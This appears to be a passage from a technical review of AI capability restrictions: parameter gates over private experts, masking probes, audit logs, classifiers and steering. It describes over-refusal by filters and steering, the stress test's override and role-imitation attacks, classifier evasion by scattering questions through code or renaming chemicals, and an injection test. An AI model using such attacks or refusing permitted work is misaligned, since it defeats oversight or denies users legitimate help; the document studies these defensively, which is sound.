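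The assumption is false in general, since lowering a single coordinate raised accuracy by up to 4.3 points in some measurements. But the proof needs it only for comparing a meet with the profiles that form it. On part B, no meet weakened a profile's suppression by more than 2.4 points, and none of these reductions was statistically significant. The table shows how far accuracy fell on part B for the meets of the three main profiles.

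| Restrictions combined | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Related subjects | Unrelated subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.18× |
| Biology and cyber | 5.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.22× |
| Chemistry and cyber | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.27× |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.37× |

Each meet withheld more of its restricted subjects than the single profiles did. All four meets also broke the fluency limit, although the biology and chemistry profiles had each stayed within it on its own.

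No similar theorem protects the subjects that the user should keep. Suppose every philosophy question starts with a margin of 1, and each of two restrictions lowers every margin by 0.6. The model answers correctly whenever the margin is above zero.

| | Margin | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.0 | 100% |
| Either restriction alone | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 100% |
| Both restrictions | 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0% |

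Each restriction alone causes no measurable loss of accuracy, but with both applied the model gets every question wrong. Their effects on the margin simply add up, and the model gives a wrong answer as soon as the margin crosses zero. Accuracy doesn't show how close the margin was to zero, so no formula based only on the two separate losses can give a useful upper limit on the combined loss. Even when both losses are zero, the limit would have to be 100%.

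This effect was small in the Qwen model. The model answered 92 questions in related subjects correctly under both the biology and the chemistry profile, and it got three of them wrong under the meet of the two profiles.

The effect was much larger when Vanagas and colleagues repeated the study on SmolLM2-1.7B, a model from a different developer. None of the three profiles alone changed accuracy on the unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. A provider that had tested each restriction separately would have approved all three, and then given a badly damaged model to a user who had all of them applied.

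The restrictions themselves worked no better on SmolLM2. On part B, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on biology and 2.5 on cyber, but the chemistry profile raised chemistry accuracy by 4.1 points. Adding the other two restrictions lowered biology accuracy by a further 6.9 points. This was the only effect of combining restrictions on SmolLM2 that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

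A provider can search for a joint profile instead of combining separate ones, and one such search found settings for several restrictions within the fluency limit. But each combination of restrictions would need its own search and test, and the number of combinations doubles with every added subject.

### Users who pool their answers

On part B, the join of the biology and chemistry profiles lowered the biology score by 3.0 points and the chemistry score by 1.2. The cyber profile lowered different coordinates from the other two, so its join with either one is the ungated model.

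This doesn't necessarily break the provider's policy. Vanagas and colleagues require a join to withhold only the subjects that no member of the group may use. If one user lacks only biology and the other lacks only chemistry, no subject is forbidden to both, so the join doesn't have to withhold either one.

Now suppose one user is denied biology and chemistry and another is denied biology and cyber. Taking the lower level within each user's profile and then the higher level between the users gives the same result as

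biology profile ∧ (chemistry profile ∨ cyber profile)

where ∧ is the meet and ∨ the join. In the Qwen experiment, the part in brackets is the ungated model, so the whole expression equals the biology profile. Pooling leaves the biology restriction exactly as strong as it was for someone with that restriction alone.

This works only if both users have the same biology profile. If the provider had searched separately for each user and found biology profiles that lowered different coordinates, the join of those profiles could be the ungated model. A provider should therefore choose one profile for each subject and use it for everyone who lacks access to that subject.

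### Removal or masking

Vanagas and colleagues conclude that their gates remove knowledge rather than just mask it. They measured the masking gap here as the fall in the model's accuracy minus the fall in the probe's, and expressed it as a share of the gap for a pure filter, which was the ungated model with scrambled answers.

| Profile | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 11% | 13% |
| Chemistry | 53% | 7% |
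| Cyber | 15% | −5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to count a large gap on part B as masking, and none of the three gaps was large. But a large gap was hardly possible with so little suppression. The biology gate lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, whereas a pure filter hides the model's whole advantage over guessing, which is about 40 points in biology.

The gaps on part B ranged from −2.8 to 5.6 percentage points, with the largest in biology. The model's accuracy in biology fell by 3.8 points, less than the gap, so the probe must have done slightly better with the gate closed than with it open. The small amount of biology missing from the answers may therefore still have been in the activations. In cyber, the answers didn't get worse, so there was nothing to classify as removed or masked. The chemistry probe was too weak to show that the knowledge was absent.

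The researchers also trained a probe at every layer. The probes detected knowledge of the restricted subjects after each of the lowered layers and at the last layer, as one would expect from a model that still answers 61% of the biology questions correctly. Even on the most favourable interpretation, the gates removed a few points' worth of knowledge, and the model could still use the rest.

Rauba and colleagues' bracket experiment removed an ability, but only by lowering the rank throughout the model. Neither experiment shows a gate that removes most of one subject and leaves the others intact.

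A looser fluency limit wouldn't necessarily help. One of the stronger profiles raised perplexity to 1.26 times the ungated model's, and its masking gap on part B was 52% of a pure filter's.

### A failed detector and withdrawn findings

Probes need access to the model's activations, which outside auditors often lack. Vanagas and colleagues hoped to detect masking from answers alone by adding a second restriction. The second restriction might disturb the masking and let correct answers return, whereas accuracy should stay low if the gate had removed the knowledge. They therefore predicted that profiles with large masking gaps would lose more of their suppression when combined with another restriction, and recorded this prediction before reading part B.

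The researchers reported the detector as a failure. Across 13 profiles, the correlation between the masking gap and the suppression given back was 0.88 on part A but −0.39 on part B, and with so few profiles the part B figure is compatible with no relationship. The researchers attribute the part A result to selection, because they had chosen the profiles and fitted the probes on that part, which distorted both quantities.

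They also withdrew two findings from part A. The first was that all three main profiles lay between pure removal and pure masking. On part B, this remained clear only for biology. The second was that adding the cyber restriction weakened the chemistry restriction. Combining the two profiles had reduced the fall in chemistry from 16.0 points to 4.9 on part A, but increased it from 5.3 to 6.9 on part B.

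## What can be audited and what can be reversed

An auditor can check refusals from the model's answers, filters from the decisions of the systems around the model, and gates from a record of which parameters ran.

| Method | What the auditor can observe | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The share of forbidden test requests that the model declines | How the model would treat a wording nobody tried |
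| Request filter | A log of each text, its score, the threshold and the action | Which harmful texts scored below the threshold |
| Parameter gate | The access decision and a record of what ran | What the remaining parameters can do |

Measuring a refusal rate requires deciding what counts as a refusal, since a model can apologise and then give half the answer. A filter makes an explicit decision, which an auditor can check by rerunning the same version of the classifier on the logged text. A gate's log describes the computation itself, such as which pool of experts processed each token.

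### The authorization stress test

Huang and Singh wrote 64 scenarios to test their gate, eight in each of eight families. The scenarios led to 152 access decisions, 56 to allow and 96 to deny. The counts per family in the table are reconstructed from the descriptions and add up to the published totals.

| Family | What happens in the scenario | Allow | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | The user tells the model to ignore the denial | 0 | 8 |
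| Role imitation | The user claims a higher role in the prompt | 0 | 8 |
| Private names | A denied prompt mentions private tools or experts by name | 0 | 8 |
| Missing metadata | The authorization field is absent | 0 | 8 |
| Malformed metadata | The field has the wrong name, type or structure | 0 | 8 |
| Mixed batch | Eight rows alternate between allow and deny | 32 | 32 |
| Changing access | The server allows, denies and again allows one request | 16 | 8 |
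| Cache isolation | The server offers a denied request an authorized cache, then starts afresh | 8 | 16 |

No private expert ran in any of the 96 denied events. The 56 allowed events used only private experts in the two layers that have them. The server also rejected every attempt to reuse a cache across policies.

The first three families are the least informative because the access check never reads the prompt. The other five test the ordinary code that handles metadata, batches and caches, where a programmer could easily have made a mistake.

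### What 96 denials without a failure can support

Suppose the 96 events were a random sample of denied requests, each with the same probability p of failing. The chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − p)⁹⁶, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/96) ≈ 3.1%

The test would then rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. A service that denied a million requests a day could still have up to about 30,000 failures a day.

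The events were not a random sample, though, and many were closely related. A third of them came from eight mixed batches that ran through the same code. Counting each scenario as one trial raises the upper limit to 4.6%, and counting each family as one trial raises it to 31%.

For a trained refusal, an estimate of this kind is about the best an auditor can get, since every new wording is a new opportunity to fail. In a gated model, the wording can affect only the router's scores, and the mask adds minus infinity to the score of every private expert. No denied request can use a private expert, whatever its text, if the following assumptions hold:

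- The access bit is correct for every row of the batch.
- Every layer with private experts applies the mask before it selects experts.
- The router's scores are finite (infinity minus infinity has no defined value), and the permitted pool has at least k experts.
- The cache contains nothing from a request with different permissions.
- The server is running the program and weights that someone has inspected.

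The stress test is better understood as a check on these assumptions. A mistake in one of them would usually cause consistent failures rather than a low failure rate such as 3%. For example, if the server gave every row in a batch the same access bit, it would fail all eight mixed-batch scenarios.

The log adds evidence about real traffic. The 3% figure is inferred for requests outside the test, whereas a complete log covers every request the server has processed, so a provider can search a month of denials for a single private selection. Together, the structural argument and the log support a much stronger claim than the sample does. A rare fault that affects both the routing and the log could still undermine that claim, for example if two simultaneous requests overwrite each other's permissions.

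Huang and Singh reduced this risk by attaching a hook to each of the 32 private experts, outside the code that writes the log. The hooks counted 931 calls, which processed 11,616 rows in total, exactly as many as the log contained. There are fewer calls than rows because one call can process several tokens. Hooks of this kind also caught the stray adapter calls under deny. However, they run inside the same program as the model, and Huang and Singh acknowledge that they are "not a kernel-level or formal proof". (A kernel is a small program that does the arithmetic on a graphics processor.)

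The public model's fingerprint was the same before and after training in all three Qwen runs and in the DeepSeek run. Changing any parameter would almost certainly have changed the fingerprint, so this is nearly conclusive evidence that training left the public model's stored parameters unchanged. It doesn't show which parameters a particular request used.

### Why comparing answers is a poor security test

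Even when a denied request can't reach the private experts, its answer can differ from the original public model's. In Huang and Singh's tests, 15 of 100 answers differed on one set of tasks, in addition to the 99 of 100 already mentioned on another. An auditor who relied on this comparison would have wrongly reported a breach.

The likely cause is rounding. Both models used BF16, a 16-bit number format that can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078. But 0.0016 + 1 rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

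To save time, servers process requests that arrive together as one batch. Kernels often add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which can change the result, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, demonstrates the effect. The researchers asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All the answers shared the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

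Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a control experiment in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They had a small Qwen model make 32,640 next-token choices, twice with inputs processed one at a time and once in batches of 32. Repeating the single-input run changed no choices, while batching changed 62. In each of those cases, the scores of the two leading tokens were less than 0.05 apart. In a separate test with 32-bit numbers, which round much more finely, batching changed none.

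Even a small rate of token changes can alter a long answer, because after one changed token the model continues from different text. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured changes at 0.3 to 1.3% of steps across five models. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, a 30-token tool call would change in 14% of cases and a 500-token answer in 92%.

These figures resemble the 15 and 99 differences, and the first set of tasks required a single tool call. But Huang and Singh didn't trace any individual difference to its cause. Their public answers also came from a separate run, apparently with different code around the model, so batch size may be only part of the explanation.

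*DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's computations, says that other requests can influence which experts a token uses in a mixture-of-experts model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how batching affects answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the type of model to which Huang and Singh added private experts. Five tests of one prompt in different batches gave two distinct answers. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter model also gave two, and the tests didn't record which experts ran, so it isn't clear that the experts caused the variation. Rounding can only replace one permitted expert with another, because the mask still excludes the forbidden pool.

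Comparing answers works better under matched conditions. On the 160 sealed tasks, the denied and public transcripts were byte-for-byte identical. But identical text doesn't rule out a breach, because a private expert could run and shift the token scores slightly without changing the top-scoring token.

Huang and Singh's first audit with DeepSeek required the scores for the whole vocabulary to match between batches of different shapes, and it failed. They then required the same expert choices for every row, but identical scores only between batches of the same shape. The original test had required a match that ordinary kernels don't provide, and they kept the failed result on record, so relaxing the test after a failure is less worrying here than it would normally be.

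### Undoing a restriction

The recovery run tests whether a gate can reopen without lasting effects. Huang and Singh gave the DeepSeek model the same 100 tasks four times and cleared its caches and other stored state between samples.

| Run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Public model | 9 |
| Allow | 36 |
| Deny | 9 |
| Recovery | 36 |

The allow and recovery outputs were identical, and so were the public and deny outputs. Recovery also reproduced the allow run exactly on both sets of Qwen tasks. This is strong evidence that closing the gate is reversible, since a closed gate changes no weights.

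Other restrictions are harder to undo or to check.

| Action | What comes back | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reopening a gate | The same parameters, and the same outputs under matched conditions | Exactly, with fingerprints, logs and outputs |
| Restoring a filter's old settings | The earlier rule for blocking text | Exactly for the settings and classifier file, and by rerunning logged texts |
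| Retraining a refusal | A new model that should answer again | Only by testing a sample of requests |
| Restoring deleted weights from a backup | The deleted parameters | Exactly for the file, but only by testing for the capability |

Retraining a model to undo its refusal training has no exact target, because further training produces new weights. The provider could instead reload the model from before the refusal training and check its fingerprint, but it would also lose every later improvement.

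Restoring removed weights may not bring back the full capability if the rest of the model has changed. Jin and colleagues' cleanup had altered the experts that stayed in Intern-S2, so putting the removed ones back restored only part of the model's biological knowledge. The problem is milder with rank reduction. In Rauba and colleagues' method, raising the rank to its maximum restores the model as it was after the provider factorised and fine-tuned it, which is not exactly the original model.

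Reversibility also creates a security risk because the restricted parameters stay on the provider's servers. Someone who steals the weights or takes control of the access system gets the capability. Permanent deletion protects against this, but no method can take back an answer that a user has already received.

### What has to work, and what a clean log can miss

Huang and Singh assume an attacker who can write any prompt, imitate privileged roles, and exploit faulty metadata, mixed batches and old caches. The attacker can't change the permission records, the weights, the program or the machine. The guarantee therefore depends on a long list of components, which form the trusted computing base:

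- the identity service and the system that stores permissions
- the code that turns permissions into masks, and the routing code
- the signed lists of approved models and private experts
- the cache manager
- the logging software and hooks
- the kernels and the machine that runs them.

A fault in any of the first four could let a denied request benefit from private experts, and a fault in the logging software could hide the breach. Huang and Singh recommend retesting mixed batches and caches after every change to the serving software. They haven't tested models spread across several servers, where permissions and logs would have to stay consistent between machines.

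Even when every component works, information can escape by routes that the log doesn't cover. Huang and Singh didn't study side channels, which reveal information through running time, memory use or other physical traces of a computation. Information could also escape if a search tool returned a restricted document or an authorized user passed on an answer. In all these cases, the log would correctly show that no denied request used a private expert.

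### What an outsider could verify

The provider controls everything on that list, so it could edit a log, leave out entries or show an outside auditor a different program from the one customers use. Research on verifying computations offers two ways for auditors to rely less on the provider's honesty.

One method uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that protects code and data even from the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains remote attestation, in which such a processor signs a report on the software it has started. Someone elsewhere can check the report because the signing key traces back to the manufacturer.

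The report contains a measurement of the software, a code that identifies it like a fingerprint. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that the measurement is of little use unless outsiders can build the same program from public source code and get the same result. Otherwise they learn only that the server runs some fixed program. The program must also have no back door, since an administrator who could log in after the measurement could change the software.

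A company can keep its model's weights secret during an audit. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a public server program that computes a digest of the private weights and includes it in the signed evidence. An audit in a protected environment links the same digest to test results. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also covers the inputs and outputs of individual requests, and it reduces overhead by using one hardware signature per batch.

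A provider could combine these parts for a parameter gate. The public program would contain the access check, the mask and the logger, and the signed report would identify the public weights and the private experts. An auditor could then confirm that the inspected code had processed a given request. Researchers would still have to build and test such a system, and auditors would have to trust the chip manufacturer. The system may also not work yet for large models, which usually need several chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that protected computing on AI chips did not yet support workloads spread over more than one chip.

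The other way is to repeat some of the computation. If the kernels add in a fixed order and the hardware and software match, a verifier can rerun a request and check for an exact match, as *DiFR* explains. But determinism slows the server. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput loss of up to 52% for Llama 3 models with one popular serving program. Chu and colleagues reduce this overhead by recomputing only the steps where the two leading tokens have similar scores, about 19% of steps for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

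To check a denied request, the auditor would need only the public model. If the server's scores exactly match the public model's, the private experts had no effect on the answer. This wouldn't prove that no private expert ran, because the server could have run one and discarded its output, but the user would have gained nothing from it. Huang and Singh started from openly available models, so outsiders could attempt this check.

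*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) avoids rounding differences between machines by replacing floating-point numbers with integers. The order of addition then makes no difference, and expert choices are reproducible to the byte. Karim recorded these choices for Qwen3-30B-A3B and other models. A model with 107 billion parameters gave exactly the same result on three connected machines as on one, but the three took 634 seconds to produce a seven-token answer. Results can still change depending on which requests are batched together, so an auditor would need a record of how the server grouped them.

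An auditor who recomputes 300 randomly chosen requests has a 95% chance of catching a server that cheats on 1% of all requests. Karim warns that a real protocol would also need a fixed rule for choosing the sample and a way to tie the server to its intermediate results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies an established approach to this problem, in which the provider commits to a record of its computation before the auditor picks parts to check.

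Neither attestation nor recomputation can establish that an approved laboratory does vaccine research or that the provider has no second server outside the audit.

### Sensitive logs and unfair policies

A detailed log is a privacy risk. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recorded which four of 32 experts a model used for each token in each of its 24 layers. From these choices alone, a second model trained on 100 million tokens recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. They conclude that providers should protect expert records as carefully as the text. An attacker might also infer expert choices from a processor's power use or performance counters, so their result makes these side channels more serious.

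An audit of non-participation needs only a record of whether each layer used the public or the private pool, which reveals far less about what the user wrote than a more detailed log. Even this shorter log shows which customers have restricted access and when they use it, so Huang and Singh recommend access controls and limits on how long providers keep such records.

A gate can also enforce an unfair policy perfectly. Suppose a provider denies virology access to every laboratory in a country whose biosafety certificates it doesn't recognise. The log would show no failures, even though legitimate researchers were refused access. Huang and Singh therefore call for a legitimate reason for each access tier and a way for users to appeal. To check that a provider meets these conditions, an auditor would need to see who applied, whom the provider rejected and why, and how it handled appeals.

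## What each method costs in task performance

Restricting access can make a model worse even for people who are entitled to use it. A filter may block a harmless request, such as the anonymous user's question about how vaccines work. A restriction may lower general performance, so everyone gets worse code or letters. It may also weaken the restricted capability for users with permission, so the biosecurity laboratory gets worse virology answers than an unrestricted model would give. The provider may also need more computing power for training or for each request.

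### How often a filter blocks requests

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a new version of Anthropic's classifiers on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026. The classifiers are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. The original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused 0.38%.

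The original version checked requests and answers separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question across a computer program or by telling the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. The new version reads each answer together with the request, which makes these tricks easier to spot but takes more computation.

To save computation, the system first runs a linear probe on activations that Sonnet has already produced. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on a small Claude model also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reached this second step. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, which protected different Claude models.

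| Design | Compute, with the first design as 100 | Production requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

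A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got the protected model to answer more than five of eight test questions about such weapons, each at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% exaggerates the improvement in refusals. The first row is a rebuilt version of the older design with its own threshold, and it refused only 0.073% of requests. The final system refused about a third fewer than that, and two intermediate designs refused fewer still. The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is weak. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the third design's rate they would have found about 1.7.

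The saving in compute is much clearer. A probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with two thresholds. The probe settles the clear cases, and a language model that needs more compute settles the rest, so the provider can adjust how much compute is used by moving the thresholds.

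The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the compute used by the first filter design, not by the model. The original classifiers added an estimated 23% to the compute needed to run the model, based on the average length of 1,000 real exchanges. If the first design in the table adds about the same amount, the final design adds a little under 1%.

Refusals made up 0.05% of this traffic, and false refusals presumably made up less, since some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous. But the rate could be much higher for some users. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the refusals fell on them, a biologist would have about 5% of their biology requests refused.

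Attackers who get past a filter may also get less accurate answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, disguised as each of two attacks required. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. This large difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### What counts as a false refusal

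Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, even without a filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one set of weights offered with two levels of safeguards, as Fable to everyone and as Mythos to vetted users. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but the classifiers around Fable still block some because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills. For this model, the filters probably cause more false refusals than the training does.

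The margin was wider for Fable 5, the previous version. SC Media quoted security researchers who tried it at release. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said it refused even to read a blog post that touched on security, and Matt Suiche said a request to write secure code triggered the safeguards. These are anecdotes, but they fit Anthropic's description of the safeguards as stricter than ideal.

According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’*, the cyber safeguards in Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives. This relative figure doesn't show how many harmless requests the filter still blocks, because false positives could have fallen from 10% of security requests to 4%, or from 0.1% to 0.04%. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August has the same limitation.

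Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to make it. It kept virology, toxicology and molecular design behind Fable 5's filter because they are dual-use. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the virus they want to protect against. If the filter blocks a vaccine developer's question about this, the block counts as correct, even though the work is legitimate. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

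Verification is meant to reduce this loss. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) keeps the two levels and invites organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos. Professionals who can't or won't apply are still subject to the filter, and a lower false-positive rate won't help them.

### What a fallback costs

A filter does not change the model's weights, so the model performs as well as before on the requests that the filter lets through. On a long task, however, the filter checks many steps, and one false alarm can switch the work to a weaker model.

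Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so comparing their scores shows the size of this effect. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proof. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened. paddo points out that none of the listed fields is cybersecurity.

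The gap of 5.1 points is about 8% of Mythos's score. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. The gap could therefore be partly luck, and Anthropic's account of what happened on the tasks is better evidence than the two scores alone. Fable users may lose less performance now that Anthropic has made the safeguards more precise.

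These results are harder to interpret than an ordinary benchmark score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score measured with the classifiers on can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them, while a score measured without them applies to a model the public can't use. Providers could publish both, as Anthropic did here.

Falling back can also make a service less secure, because a filter can send suspicious requests to a model less able to handle them. In one of Anthropic's tests, an attacker hid instructions in material that the model read while programming. The safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack came through it. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. In ordinary use, far fewer requests would look like attacks and trigger the switch.

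### The price of steering towards refusal

Activation steering adds almost no computation, since it only adds a small correction to vectors that the model computes anyway. Its main drawback is that the model refuses more often. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless prompts designed to catch models that refuse too readily. They counted a full refusal as 1 and a partial refusal as 0.5.

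Refusals rose by 10 to 18 percentage points with the refusal direction, or with the trained objects after the effect of the comparison documents was subtracted. Safety instructions in the system prompt raised refusals somewhat less. The trained objects also lowered scores on tests of programming and tool use, though some versions lowered them much less than others, and the size of the drop varied between training runs.

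The increase of 10 to 18 points is not directly comparable to a filter's 0.05%, because it was measured on prompts written to sound risky, and most production traffic is nothing like them. The models tested were also much smaller than Sonnet.

A provider can choose how much performance to give up by adjusting the strength of the steering. Lowet and Kurzeja found that as they strengthened the steering, the model gradually resisted more attacks and answered fewer harmless requests. A provider could therefore leave steering off for the verified laboratory.

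### What the private experts add

Huang and Singh measured how much better the model uses tools when the gate to their private experts is open. They fixed two sets of test tasks before seeing any results from the trained models. The first consists of 100 examples from ToolMind, the collection that also supplied the training data. The tools in these examples did not appear in training, and the model must produce exactly the right calls in the right order.

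The second set comes from ToolFailBench, a separate benchmark. In 75 of its tasks, the model needs a tool and fails if it skips the call, ignores the result or makes up a result. Huang and Singh tested six versions of Qwen on both sets.

| Version | ToolMind, 100 tasks | ToolFailBench, 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| Public model with authorization stated in the prompt | 56.0% | 54.7% |
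| Router free to mix public and private experts | 56.0% | 58.7% |
| Untrained private pool behind the mask | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Trained private pool behind the mask | 61.0% | 72.0% |
| Matched LoRA adapter | 55.0% | 70.7% |

In the middle rows, telling the model that it has authorization gained three tasks on ToolFailBench and none on ToolMind, so the wording of the prompt can't account for most of the improvement. Extra parameters don't help by themselves either, since the untrained pool lowered performance and training had to recover that loss before it could produce any gain.

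Huang and Singh later put the LoRA adapter, which was matched to the private pool in size and training data, behind a gate. In that run, it scored 54.0% on ToolMind and 72.0% on ToolFailBench, each a change of one task from its earlier score. Differences of one or two tasks between versions therefore mean little.

### Five tasks out of a hundred

Every version attempted the same tasks, so researchers can compare the versions in pairs. The test uses only the tasks on which the two versions differ, because tasks that both pass or both fail don't show which is better. On ToolMind, the private experts succeeded on five tasks where the public model failed, and the reverse never happened.

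Suppose the private experts made no real difference. Each of these five tasks would then be like a coin toss, and the chance that all five favoured the private experts would be

p = (1/2)⁵ = 0.03125

This is the one-sided form of McNemar's exact test, which tests only whether the private experts are better. The two-sided form tests for a difference in either direction, so it adds the chance that all five tasks favour the public model, which gives a p-value of 0.0625.

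The five-point gain is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold on the one-sided test but not on the two-sided one. Huang and Singh chose the one-sided test in advance, but the untrained pool shows that private experts can also make the model worse, which is a good reason to test in both directions. The gain is best read as tentative, and Huang and Singh call the evidence limited.

Their 95% interval for the gain runs from 1 to 10 points and seems to exclude zero. They calculated it by repeatedly drawing new sets of tasks at random from the results. The results included no task that only the public model solved, so no draw could contain one. The interval therefore isn't separate evidence that the gain is real.

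The result on ToolFailBench is much stronger. The private experts did better on all 16 tasks where the versions differed, and the probability of this happening by chance is (1/2)¹⁶, or about 0.000015. Testing two benchmarks makes a chance result more likely, so Huang and Singh applied the Holm correction, which doubles the smaller of the two p values, in this case to only 0.00003.

The public and private models ran separately, and small numerical differences between runs can change answers. Huang and Singh therefore compared the open and closed gates in the same program. With the gate closed, the model completed 41 tasks, three more than in the separate public run, so the gain from opening the gate shrank from 21.3 points to 17.3. The results differed on 13 tasks, all of which the model completed only with the gate open.

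### A second set of judges

A fixed program scored the answers on ToolFailBench as successes or failures, and it could have favoured one version's style. Huang and Singh therefore had three language models judge 300 answers from the public model, the private experts and the LoRA adapter, without showing which version had written each one. All three judges gave the same label to 84.7% of the answers. An answer without a majority label counted as a failure.

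| Version | Successes by the fixed program | Successes by majority of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 38 of 75 | 26 of 75 |
| Private experts | 54 of 75 | 40 of 75 |
| Matched LoRA adapter | 53 of 75 | 38 of 75 |

The judges were stricter with all three versions, but the private experts' lead over the public model shrank only slightly, from 21.3 points to 18.7. This time the private experts did better on 16 tasks and the public model on two (one-sided p = 0.0007).

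The judges and the program disagreed on success in about a fifth of cases, so the absolute scores are uncertain. The gain is more certain, although language models can share mistakes that human judges would notice.

A model trained on tool use may also call tools when it shouldn't. In the 25 ToolFailBench tasks that needed no tool, the public model and the private experts each behaved correctly in 24, and the LoRA adapter in 22. The higher scores therefore don't come from calling tools at every opportunity.

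### Private experts or LoRA?

On ToolFailBench, the private experts and the LoRA adapter differed on only three tasks. On ToolMind, the private experts did better on seven tasks and the adapter did better on one (one-sided p = 0.035, two-sided p = 0.07). This was a secondary comparison, so it is weak evidence that private experts are more useful than LoRA.

The adapter ended at a lower validation loss than the private experts, even though its loss fell by a smaller percentage. The drop was 38.2% for the adapter and 41.7% for the private experts.

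| | Loss before training | Loss after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private experts | 0.984 | 0.573 | 41.7% |
| Matched LoRA adapter | 0.898 | 0.555 | 38.2% |

The starting points differ because the untrained private pool disrupts the model, while a new LoRA adapter normally starts with a correction of zero and leaves the model unchanged. If 0.898 is therefore the public model's loss, the private experts improved on it by about 36%, slightly less than the adapter did. Part of their larger reduction came from repairing the damage that the new pool had caused.

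Training either version took little computation. The private experts needed about 73 minutes to process their 16 million training tokens at the speed Huang and Singh recorded. They take up about 0.3 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. An authorized request should need about as much computation as a public one, since the layer runs private experts of the same size in place of public ones.

### Where the gain appeared and where it didn't

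Opening the gate improved DeepSeek-V2-Lite more than Qwen, raising its score from 9% to 36% on a recovery test of 100 ToolMind tasks. Results differed on 27 tasks, and the model did better with the gate open on all of them. A fair coin would land heads 27 times in a row about once in 134 million tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

The test was close to the training data, though. ToolMind requires an exact match, and part of the gain may come from learning how tool calls are written in that collection. Huang and Singh did not test DeepSeek on any other benchmark or train a LoRA adapter for it.

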